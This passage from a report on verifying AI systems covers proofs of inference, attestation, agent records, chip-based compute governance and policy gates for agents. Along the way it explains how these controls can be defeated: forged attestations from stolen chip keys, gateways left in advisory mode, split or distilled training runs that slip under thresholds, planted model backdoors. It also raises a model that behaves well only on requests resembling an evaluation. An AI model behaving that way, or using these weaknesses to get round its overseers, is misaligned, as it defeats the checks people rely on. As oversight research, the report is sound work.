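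Help Net Security reports that the team warns that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and does not promise that all three match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand. Agreement on test proofs is reassuring, but a test set can miss the malformed proof that an attacker would send.

Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs, either. A fault there should not let a false statement through, since the checking program does not rely on the prover's honesty, but it could expose the weights if the program masked them badly. So the customer depends mainly on the checking program, and the provider on the proving program. Infobae adds that anyone who measures how long a proof takes to produce might learn something about the weights, a risk the team did not address in this version.

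### The model in the proof and the model in service

FlashProve's proof covers a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differs from the one most providers would run. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds after each step, sometimes differently on different machines. The proof's equations are exact, so FlashProve uses an integer version of the model with weights compressed to four bits. That version always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas commercial chatbots usually choose with some randomness. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens and supports only mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

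The rounding has large effects. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the team compared 192 replies produced by ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's first choices. None of the replies matched at every position. A long reply offers many chances to differ. If two versions agreed on 98 tokens in every 100, only about 2 per cent of 200-token replies would match throughout. An honest provider who served the floating-point model therefore could not have proved any of the 192 replies under the strict rule. FlashProve has a looser rule that tolerates some departures from the first choice, but a provider could use that tolerance to interfere with the text.

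In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to FlashProve mainly because of this mismatch. An honest provider will sometimes fail to produce a proof, and these failures leak information about the hidden calculation because they depend on it. Song proposes that the provider run its normal software, commit to a record of the calculation and prove only randomly chosen parts of it, with an allowance for rounding.

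Song's guarantee depends on how much cheating one will tolerate. If at least half of the calculation is bad, each random sample has at most a 1 in 2 chance of missing the bad part, and 105 samples have at most a 1 in 2^105 chance of all missing it. Song assumes that a cheat may try 2^64 times, which raises the chance that any attempt succeeds to only about 1 in 2^41. He takes 105 samples from each of three pools, 315 in all. To catch a provider who falsifies a tenth of the calculation, he needs 2,073 samples, and the work of proving rises roughly in proportion. With the default 315 samples, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation on every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, corrupt far more than half.

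Song is an independent researcher, and his paper is a preprint. The main test of his newest proving program used a model with 0.6 billion weights, and one proof took 450 seconds of GPU time at a weaker security setting. He lists part of the program's zero-knowledge argument as unfinished. His objection to integer models is better supported than his claim to have overcome it, because the 192 replies come from FlashProve's own team.

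### A correct calculation of a false answer

A proof of inference does not show whether the reply is true or harmless. If the committed model names Sydney as the capital of Australia or gives instructions for making a poison, the provider can prove that the model produced that reply. The equations describe how the weights turn one text into another, and they contain no facts about Australia or poisons. When a model uses a search engine or a database, Song's proof can cover the use of the result, but he excludes whether the result was right.

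The proof does not show that the model ran when the customer asked. Song points out that his guarantee is that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, and the provider may assemble that record afterwards. Most customers want the reply that the model would have given, so this makes no difference to them.

Knowing which model the fingerprint belongs to matters more. A provider could commit to a cheap model from the start and sell it under the name of an expensive one, and every proof would still pass. The customer needs someone to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the advertised model, and a regulator needs to know that it belongs to the model the evaluators tested.

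Used this way, provable inference would fix one of the failures in the release case from the start of the report, where a tester left a safety filter switched on and the signed score of 3.1 per cent was false. If each of the 1,000 test replies had needed a proof against the fingerprint of the model file, the refusals inserted by the filter would have failed, because the model would have answered differently. At FlashProve's speed, proofs for a thousand requests of 1,024 tokens would take about two and a half hours on one GPU and checking them would take under five hours, which is a short time for a decision the laboratory cannot reverse.

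South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) developed this use of proofs for model evaluations in general. They run a model with secret weights on a public set of inputs, prove each output and combine the proofs into a certificate that the model reached a stated score. The proof must also cover how the score is calculated. This is simple when each question has one recorded correct answer. When someone must judge whether a reply would really help a hacker, the proof can show that the judgments were added up correctly, but it can't verify the judgments themselves.

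### Proving a sample of the replies

A provider that cannot afford to prove every reply can prove a random sample. In IMMACULATE, a framework described by Scaramuzza and colleagues, the provider links all its replies in a chain of hashes, so it must fix every reply before it learns which ones the checker will pick. It then proves only those. At FlashProve's rate, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7 per cent to the GPU bill.

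The protection from random checks depends on how often the provider cheats. Suppose it sends 100,000 replies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked, and swaps the model for 1,000 of them. The chance that the checker picks none of the swapped replies is about 37 per cent. If the provider swaps the model for 10,000, that chance falls below 1 in 20,000. Sampling therefore works well against a provider that cheats to save money, because small-scale cheating saves little, but poorly against someone who wants to alter a single reply to a single person.

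Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, instead check a random sample of the steps within a calculation. The provider commits to every intermediate number, then reveals those along a few random paths through the network. On an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion weights, this cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Another low-overhead option is special hardware that signs a report of the program it ran, but as Song notes, the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware.

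### Following a model back to its data

A customer may also want to know how the provider trained the model. Training is a long series of small corrections to the weights, and a developer can prove that each one was calculated correctly. For example, a toy model might predict a price by multiplying a size by its only weight, 4. For a size of 2 it predicts 8, but the true price is 10. A standard training rule calculates the slope of the squared error, 2 · (8 − 10) · 2 = −8, and moves the weight by an eighth of that in the opposite direction, from 4 to 5, which makes the new prediction 10. A developer who has committed to the old weight, the example and the new weight can prove that applying the rule to the old weight and the example gives the new weight.

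A chain of such proofs from the random starting weights to the finished model would show that only the committed data shaped it. It could also support the claim that something, such as a certain novel, was not in the training data, which a published list of sources cannot establish by itself. This would rule out only the exact text, and the data might still contain a long summary of the novel or a copy with the names changed. If the developer started from somebody else's finished model, the chain would not cover the data used to train that model.

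In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) extend the chain in both directions. Their framework has six stages:

1. checking that the raw data is authentic, for example through digital signatures on photographs;
2. selecting the data and converting it into a form suitable for training;
3. training the model;
4. evaluating it;
5. using it to answer requests;
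6. removing the influence of particular data when somebody has a right to its deletion.

Each stage would come with a commitment to its inputs and outputs, and a proof of the step between them. One stage's committed output must be the next stage's input. Otherwise, a developer could prove that it trained honestly on one dataset and that its replies came honestly from a model trained on another.

Balan and colleagues knew of no project that had built the whole chain. Researchers had mostly worked on single stages, and the second stage lacked full verification. Even the first stage is difficult. Some cameras sign each photograph as they take it, but cropping the picture invalidates the signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then anyone who trusts the picture must also trust the software, and an attacker who controlled the software could sign any image.

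Computing time is a further obstacle. Scaramuzza and colleagues mention ZKAudit, a system that proves how a model was trained and that its data has certain properties, such as copyright status, without revealing the model or the data. The models were a recommendation system and an image classifier small enough for a phone. For large language models, FlashProve's proofs take 72 times as long as the model takes to read the text. If the same multiple applied to training, proving a 100-day run would take nearly 20 years on the same machines. No one has measured the real multiple for training at that scale.

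A complete chain would still leave the choice of data and method to the developer. A developer who wanted a model to recommend one company's products could put thousands of flattering reviews in the dataset, commit to that dataset and prove that the training was carried out correctly.

### Audits on demand

Most companies have no cryptographers to decide which of these proofs they need. Scaramuzza and colleagues designed a framework for these companies, called ZKMLOps, which makes proofs a routine part of building and maintaining a model. A software architect and an engineer first write down the purpose of the audit, the stage of the model's life it concerns, the object under audit (such as a model, a dataset or a score) and the proof system they will use. The framework then stores the files, runs the proof system and tracks each step. In the researchers' example from financial risk, an auditor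 wants evidence that an approved model produced a certain result from approved data.

Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their framework with two proof systems, on models for tabular data and on image classifiers of increasing size. The framework's coordination took a stable amount of time, which became negligible as the models grew, but the proofs themselves still required heavy computation. They conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, where an authority asks about a particular case, and that methods requiring less computation are useful elsewhere. FlashProve's figures support this conclusion, since proving costs that would ruin a chatbot business are manageable for a thousand test questions.

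The researchers claim only that their proofs confirm "well-defined computational statements", which an auditor then uses as evidence when deciding whether a company complied with the law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A company could prove that a certain model produced a certain credit score, but it could not prove mathematically that the employee who reviewed the score was paying attention.

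They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars ran cleanly during official tests and polluted on the road. Comparing fingerprints of the software would not have exposed this, because the cars carried the same software in both places, and it detected when it was being tested. The comparison would have caught a carmaker that changed the software after the test. An AI model could likewise behave well whenever a request resembles an evaluation. Its weights would be identical in the laboratory and in service, so every proof of inference would pass.

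### Writing fairness into the rule

Besides showing how somebody made or used a model, a proof can cover the pattern of the model's results, if the specification includes a standard for them. South and colleagues' certificates can state that a model meets a measure of fairness, and Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system by Toreini and others that verifies two such measures, demographic parity and equalised odds. Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group, and equalised odds requires it to make each kind of error at the same rate in every group.

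This means the compliance guarantee covers part of a moral standard. But several standards could reasonably be called "fair", and they conflict for a mathematical reason.

Suppose the tax office replaces its threshold with an AI model that flags returns for audit. Five quantities describe how it treats a group of taxpayers:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who cheated.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged people who cheated.
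- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of cheats whom the model missed.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of honest people whom it flagged.
- *N* is the number of people in the group.

The group contains *pN* cheats, and the model flags (1 − FNR) · *pN* of them. For each cheat it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV honest people, by the definition of precision. Multiplying the two gives the number of honest people flagged, and dividing by the number of honest people, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

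FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For a given precision and false-negative rate, a model's false-positive rate in a group depends on the group's base rate but not on its size. If two groups have different base rates, a model with the same precision and false-negative rate in both must therefore have different false-positive rates, unless it never flags an honest person.

Take two groups of 1,000 taxpayers, a precision of 0.8 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 in each:

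| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cheats | 500 | 200 |
| Honest people | 500 | 800 |
| Cheats flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 0.8 | 160/200 = 0.8 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

The office can truthfully certify that audit letters are equally accurate in both groups, since four in five recipients in each group cheated. But an honest member of group A is four times as likely to receive a letter as an honest member of group B.

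The office could equalise the error rates instead. If it loosened the model for group B until the false-positive rate reached 0.20 there too, it would flag 160 honest people along with the 160 cheats. It could then certify equalised odds, but only half of its letters to group B would go to cheats, compared with four in five of its letters to group A. Or it could keep the precision at 0.8 and lower group A's false-positive rate to 0.05. By the formula, group A's false-negative rate would then be 0.8, so the office would catch only 100 of the group's 500 cheats.

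A zero-knowledge proof can certify any of these arrangements, and choosing between them is a moral decision. One argument for equal precision is that the office should act on equally strong evidence against everyone. The argument for equal false-positive rates is that an honest woman in group A should not face a greater risk of an audit because her neighbours cheat. How much weight each argument deserves depends partly on what an audit does to an innocent person, which can range from the nuisance of a letter asking for one receipt to the serious harm of an investigation that freezes her bank account for a year.

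The base rates may be wrong. If the office audited group A more often in the past, it will have found more of that group's cheats, and its records will exaggerate the difference between the groups. A proof based on those records will certify fairness relative to them.

### Who chooses the test data

A fairness proof covers a particular set of cases, so a model owner who chooses the set can pass with an unfair model. Suppose the office keeps the model in the table but wants to certify equal false-positive rates. Of the 500 honest people in group A, the model flagged 100 and left 400 alone. The office selects 20 of the flagged people and 380 of the others, which gives a false-positive rate of 20/400, or 0.05, the same as in group B. The proof passes because the model did produce those results. Signatures from the taxpayers would not expose the trick, because each selected return is genuine.

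South and colleagues use public inputs, which helps because outsiders can inspect the test set and ask who is missing from it. But an owner who knows the test set in advance can adjust the model to do well on those cases alone. The owner should therefore commit to the model before anyone draws the cases, and should have no control over the draw, as in the redesigned visa lottery. In Toreini's system, which has handled more than 1,000 participants, the participants post encrypted entries on a public board, and the results can be checked without exposing the model or the data. Each entry comes with a proof that it is well formed, but a well-formed entry can still record the wrong outcome.

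The tax office could avoid selection by proving the measure over all of the year's returns. Since it already publishes a commitment for every return, anyone could count them to check that none was missing. The proofs would also have to refer to the fingerprint of the model in daily use. Otherwise, the office could certify one model and decide cases with another.

That would work for demographic parity, which requires only the decisions and each person's group, and for precision, because the audits show which flagged people had cheated. The false-positive rate also requires the number of honest people among those the model did not flag, whom the office never examined. To estimate that number, the office would have to audit a random sample of people it has no reason to suspect, and someone would have to decide whether a certificate of fairness justifies those audits.

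## Hardware that reports or restricts what a computer runs

A processor can sign a statement of what it is running. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but to accept it as evidence, the customer must trust the processor and the company that made it.

Hardware can report what software a computer is running, which engineers call remote attestation. Cloud companies already offer this to customers who process secret data on rented computers. Similar hardware could also stop a computer from doing what a rule forbids, and several proposals for AI treaties depend on that.

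### From a measurement to a key

Suppose the laboratory wants to lease its model to a hospital, which insists on using its own servers so that patients' records stay in the building. The laboratory sends the hospital the encrypted weights and keeps the decryption key on a laboratory server called a key broker. The broker should release the key only to a machine running an approved program, which answers doctors' questions and has no function for copying the weights.

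The hospital's processor has a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. If the hardware works as intended, neither the operating system nor the hospital's administrators can read or change what is inside. Processing data in such areas is called confidential computing. The exchange between the hospital and the laboratory takes five steps.

1. As the approved program loads into the protected area, the processor measures it, which means hashing it. One common method starts with *M* = 0 and, for each component *c*, replaces *M* with *H*(*M*, *H*(*c*)). A change to any component, or to the order in which they load, gives a different final *M*.
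2. The program asks the broker for the key. The broker replies with a challenge, a random number *n* that it has never used before.
3. The program generates a new pair of keys. The processor then signs *M*, *n* and the public key of the pair, *t*, using a private key that belongs to this one chip and should never leave it.
4. The broker checks the signature and then a chain of certificates. The chip maker's main key has signed a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key has signed one for the key in the chip. The broker also checks that the maker has not revoked any of them.
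5. If *n* is the number it sent and *M* is on its list of approved measurements, the broker encrypts the decryption key with *t* and sends it. Only the program in the protected area can open it.

The challenge stops the hospital from saving Monday's report, replacing the program, and sending the same report again on Friday. Signing *t* prevents an administrator from attaching his own public key to a genuine report to receive the decryption key himself.

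*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives a general model of such exchanges that does not depend on the make of processor. In this model, the hospital's machine is the attester, the verifier evaluates its report, and the relying party acts on the result. The laboratory's broker is both verifier and relying party. A regulator who only wanted to know what the hospital was running would not need a key broker. She could accept the result from a separate verifier, and *EAT Attestation Results* (Voit, Trofimov and Birkholz, 2026) defines a message format for sending it.

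### What the broker learns and whom it must trust

The exchange establishes that software with the measurement *M* started on a certain kind of chip, and that the report was signed with a genuine key after the broker chose *n*, but only if nobody has stolen the key.

The measurement identifies the software but does not show whether it is good. Somebody at the laboratory has to judge that beforehand by reading the source code, then build the program from it and add the resulting hash to the list. Testing, however, does not identify the software. In a joint paper on downloadable models, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". They advise companies to check the developer's signature on a model file before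 testing the model.

Recent experiments support that advice. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a model made by Alibaba, and the altered model leaked a project's login credentials when triggered. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted another backdoor by changing about one in 5,000 of a model's parameters. A broker that expected the original file's hash would detect either change. If the original developer had planted the backdoor, the hash would match and the model would still leak the credentials.

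The measurement also describes the software only as it was when it loaded. If an attacker exploits a bug in the approved program an hour later, *M* stays the same. The report does not show where the machine is or who owns it, either. A competitor who obtained the encrypted weights and ran the approved program on the same kind of chip could produce a report the broker would accept, unless the broker checked it against a list of the hospital's own chips.

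The laboratory's trusted base therefore includes the chip maker's design, factory, firmware and signing keys, as well as the approved program and whoever approved it. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) gives a similar list and adds that attestation does not prove that a policy is the right one. Siddique is an executive at OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing. He writes that such evidence narrows the set of parties one must trust but "does not reduce that set to nobody".

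### TRACE and the records of AI agents

The broker makes one decision about one program. An AI agent may take thousands of actions in a day, and an auditor may later want to know which rules applied to them. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for recording this. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The foundation announced the transfer on 25 August 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). OPAQUE, AMD and Intel sell products that TRACE would make more useful, so the published specification is better evidence of what TRACE does than their statements about it.

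AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the developer preview, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. It is a single signed file that contains:

- the agent's identity, and the name of its model with a hash of the weights;
- the kind of processor and the measurement of the software;
- a hash of the policy, and whether the system was enforcing it;
- a label for the data, in this case "confidential";
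- the number of calls the agent made to outside tools, which is three, and a hash of their transcript;
- the origin of the software build;
- a verifier's result, "affirming", and the address of an entry in a public log.

TRACE uses existing formats for most of these entries. The whole file follows the Entity Attestation Token, and the roles come from Birkholz and colleagues' architecture. The agent's identity uses the SPIFFE format, the build uses SLSA, the verifier's result uses EAR and the log uses SCITT. These are not equally mature, although the Linux Foundation calls them proven industry standards. The architecture is an informational document outside the official standards track, and EAR was still a draft in May.

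It is also unclear who will do the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) first reported that an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, would host it. The magazine corrected the article after learning that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

OPAQUE (2026) quotes its chief executive as saying that TRACE lets people prove what AI agents "actually did", but the software that currently produces the records supports a narrower claim. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), this software is a gateway between the agent and its tools. When it starts, the hardware measures the gateway's code, policy and settings. The gateway then checks each call against the policy and logs the decision. Siddique confirms that a record currently covers which tools the agent called, whether the policy allowed each call and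 which policy the gateway had loaded. The tools run outside the protected area, so the record can show that the agent asked a bank's server to make a payment, but not what the server did. The start-up measurement also excludes the model, so an auditor needs other evidence that the hash of the weights is right.

An auditor must also read the settings in the record. In enforcing mode, the gateway blocks calls that the policy forbids, while in advisory mode it logs the violation and lets the call through. The signature is valid in both modes. The gateway can also run on an ordinary computer for trials, where it signs its records without proof from hardware. By default, it treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours.

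The sample record shows that a well-formed file can still contain errors. Its time of issue, written as a count of seconds since 1970, is 23 June 2025, but the address of its log entry contains the date 23 June 2026, and its model's version number appears to be a date in October 2025. The mistake is harmless in a programmer's example, but a signature would not correct it in a real record.

As with the laboratory's release check, even a complete and accurate record would not show that the policy was good. If the policy let the agent pay any registered supplier, a fraudster could register and collect payments that the record listed as permitted.

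### Keeping weights on approved machines

In September 2026 OPAQUE released a second specification, the Weight Custody Manifest, for cases like that of the laboratory and the hospital. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains that the builder of a model signs conditions for its use, and a key broker releases the decryption key only to a machine that proves it meets them. The exchange follows the five steps above. The conditions can require an attestation from the GPU as well as from the main processor. The builder can withdraw access later.

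Anyone can download a test suite of 91 checks, and the published software passes all of them. But the checks run on synthetic evidence, with invented certificates in place of a chip maker's, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program as one ordinary process with a placeholder key. The 91 passes therefore show that the program's logic works as written, but a builder still has to test the machine it plans to use. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. It also says that two independent builds of its software gave identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds let outsiders confirm that a program comes from the published source code.

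Testing cannot remove the more basic limit that, as Help Net Security points out, a valid signature could come from the chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. Such an attacker could write the approved *M* into a report, add the broker's *n* and his own *t*, and sign it on any computer. The report would pass every check, and the broker would send him the decryption key. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft. By then the attacker may have copied the weights, and withdrawing his access would not get them back.

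Researchers have published physical attacks on the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors, including attacks that extract attestation keys. SecurityWeek reports that one of these attacks also defeats the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, which relies on those processors. Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds that the latest research does not change that position. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these products are supposed to guard against physical access.

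The manufacturers are entitled to define what they promise, and the limit may be acceptable to a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The provider guards its buildings and would lose its business if customers caught it attacking its own machines. The hospital, however, owns the server and controls access to the room. Siddique says that the Weight Custody Manifest "protects the model from the customer", yet he also writes that attestation assumes an attacker without physical possession of the machine. That assumption fails when the customer keeps the machine on its own premises. The laboratory would be safer if the server were housed by a third party that both sides trusted, though the hospital would then have to give up some of the control it wanted.

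Releasing keys through hardware is only a small part of protecting a model. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls to protect weights from organised criminals and dishonest insiders.

### Chips that enforce laws and treaties

A government may want to control how much computation developers use, whatever program they run. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the rules tried so far in the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

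Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, collected 20 mechanisms that could monitor computation, verify claims about it or enforce limits on it. He rates a mechanism as "deployable" if working systems or prototypes exist, and as "near-term" if it needs engineering but no new research. He rates it as "needs research" if the idea is plausible but nobody has a working prototype, and as "speculative" if there is no clear way to build it. Some mechanisms have two ratings because a simple version is easier to build than a robust one.

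| Function | Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Recognising AI training from its pattern of activity | Deployable if users cooperate; near-term if they try to hide it |
| Monitoring | Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Monitoring | Measuring power use | Deployable as a rough signal; near-term for identifying AI |
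| Monitoring | Counting operations on the chip | Needs research |
| Monitoring | Locating chips | Near-term in software; needs research in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Monitoring | Registering and tracking chips | Near-term; analysis of trade data deployable |
| Verification | Attesting AI workloads in protected areas | Needs research |
| Verification | Proving how a model was trained | Needs research |
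| Verification | Records from a separate guard processor | Needs research |
| Verification | Attestation tied to renewable licences | Near-term on commercial hardware; needs research against strong attackers |
| Verification | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative |
| Verification | Inspecting sites | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Refusing cloud service | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Limiting connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on it |
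| Enforcement | Off-switches built into chips | Needs research |
| Enforcement | Disabling chips remotely | Needs research; politically speculative |
| Enforcement | Export controls | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Licensing large training runs | Deployable for reporting; needs research for enforcement by hardware |
| Enforcement | Controlling chip factories and their equipment | Deployable in part; near-term as a full system |

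The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, as Ansari acknowledges, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Attestation appears low in the table, even though commercial products exist, because a regulator would need it to cover a whole training run. In April 2026 Ansari reported that protected areas could not yet extend across several GPUs, while the largest training runs use thousands.

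Locating a chip is one of the easier tasks. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes *s* seconds, the chip is at most *cs*/2 away, where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres per second. An answer after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make a chip on another continent seem nearby. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari reviews, estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than a million dollars over several years. Like the key broker, this method can fail if someone extracts the chip's key, because that person could then answer from an ordinary computer near the server.

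Counting operations on the chip is much harder. In a design by Petrie, each chip holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working unless an authority sends a new signed licence. Thousands of small security blocks enforce this, each controlling some essential part of the chip. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once each block also has to resist attempts to read its secrets or disturb its calculations.

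Another design seals a single guard processor and the AI chip in an enclosure. The guard processor monitors everything that passes in and out, and it erases its secrets if somebody breaks in. This design is easier to protect, but one successful attack defeats it. GPUs already contain counters that a regulator could use sooner, but engineers built them to find faults, and a GPU's owner could access them through the firmware.

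Nobody has built and tested the security blocks or the guard processor. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough of the world's chips have the new hardware. By those estimates, work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. Governments can impose such designs only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks that concentration could fade by about 2032 or last until 2036.

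Treaties would depend most on the mechanisms that are least ready. A national regulator can order a domestic cloud company to hand over its records, but a state cannot compel a rival it suspects of cheating to do the same, and it will not rely on the rival's own figures. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore want the US government to speed up work on verification between parties that distrust each other. Site inspections are the main exception for now, and Ansari considers them both deployable and valuable for a treaty. However, they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring.

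Ansari argues that a treaty can rely on chips that a state could break into, as long as an attack leaves traces that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of diverted material. A state with a good laboratory can open and probe a chip, but doing so to thousands, one at a time, would cost too much. A backdoor added at the design stage or in the factory is a greater danger, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

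Licensing chips also raises a political objection that better engineering would not answer. If chips stop working without a signed licence, whoever signs the licences can shut down another country's data centres. At present that power would fall to the few states that control chip production, above all the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, inspects nuclear plants with the consent of member states and cannot switch them off. Petrie and others have proposed that licences should need the approval of several governments, but nobody has worked out in detail which ones. A country that never agreed to the arrangement could accept that the licensing mechanism works as specified and still deny that anyone had the right to install it.

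### Why computation is only a proxy for danger

Even a perfect meter would show how many operations a chip performed, not what they produced. For a language model that uses all its weights on every token, a common rule of thumb is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of operations in training, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeds it. The formula has no term for what the data contain, so a model trained on poetry and a model trained on papers about viruses can have the same count.

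Regulators count training computation for practical reasons. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can deny chips to a buyer, and inspectors can measure computation more easily than a model's skill at hacking. More computation has also generally produced more capable models.

As methods improve, developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. They can also avoid a threshold on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, describe a developer who trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Someone else might give a finished model a dangerous skill through further training, which typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original computation. A model can also perform better by using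 more computation on each answer, which a threshold on training computation doesn't count.

Developers could also disguise a large training run by splitting it into smaller ones. RAND, a research organisation, calculates that the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train BLOOM, a language model, could be presented as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each. Cloud companies that do not share their records would struggle to recognise these runs as one project. Small companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. Mueller, a sceptic quoted by Ansari, concludes that governing AI through computation would require control over all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. He may be too pessimistic about the largest models, since it is still unclear whether distributed training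 can match their scale.

A threshold is therefore more useful for choosing which models to examine first than for deciding which are safe. The laboratory's model could stay below 10^25 operations and still help with 30 per cent of break-in requests, while a much larger model could refuse nearly all. Regulators could lower the threshold to catch dangerous small models, but Puri, another researcher in Ansari's review, warns that this would disrupt many harmless projects at universities and businesses.

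## Checks that stop an action before it takes effect

Limits on computation apply while a developer trains a model. Once trained, the model may work as an agent that pays bills, sends messages or changes software, and any of these actions can do harm. A policy gate checks each action and blocks any that breaks a fixed rule, as the laboratory's publishing software did with model files.

### Three requirements from 1972

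The idea is half a century older than AI agents. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and feared that one of them would write a program to read files he was not cleared for. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. This mechanism compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what each user may do. The panel set three requirements for it:

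- nobody can tamper with it;
- every attempt passes through it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A user who can alter the enforcement mechanism can switch off the rule. Designers have to treat any program that is allowed to bypass the mechanism as part of it, and protect and examine that program just as carefully. The mechanism must be small enough for someone to establish that it works in every case. A policy with six yes-or-no conditions has 2^6 = 64 combinations of answers, and a tester can try them all, but 60 conditions give more than a billion billion combinations, which is too many to test.

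The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of the memory. But programs needed the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The whole operating system could be treated as the mechanism instead, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also broken into it. Anderson added that a failed break-in would have shown only that those attackers had found no flaw.

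The panel assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that guards keep intruders away from the machine and that the hardware works. A gate for AI agents depends on the same things.

### One deployment from request to log

Salfeld-Nebgen's gate for AI agents, whose conditions for deploying new software appeared at the start of the report, is a modern version. The agent may plan and write software freely, but it has no password for the servers that customers use. To deploy anything, it has to send a request to a separate program, the hub.

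1. The agent declares its intent to deploy. The hub replies with a random identifier, such as int-7f3a, and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed attestations from three independent services. One runs the tests, one keeps the record of code reviews and one scans for vulnerabilities. In the paper's example, the test service reports that the tests passed and exercised 94.2 per cent of the code. Its message includes the identifier and expires at 12:05.
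3. The hub checks each signature against its list of registered keys. It also checks that every message carries the right identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies its fixed policy, including the 80 per cent minimum for test coverage, to the attested facts. The same facts always produce the same decision, and the hub refuses unless the policy permits the action.
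5. The hub records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log, so that an outsider can repeat the checks. If the answer was yes, it deploys the software itself or gives the agent a signed permit for that one action.

Suppose the agent's tests cover only 74.2 per cent of the code. The agent cannot change the figure to 94.2, because the signature would no longer match. It also cannot reuse a good result from yesterday, because that message carries a different identifier. If the test result is good but the second reviewer doesn't approve until 12:10, the result will have expired and the agent must ask for a new one.

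A completed action produces a signed receipt, which a later policy can require as evidence. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, an agent cannot prescribe a drug for a transferred patient until it has a receipt for the release of her medical records.

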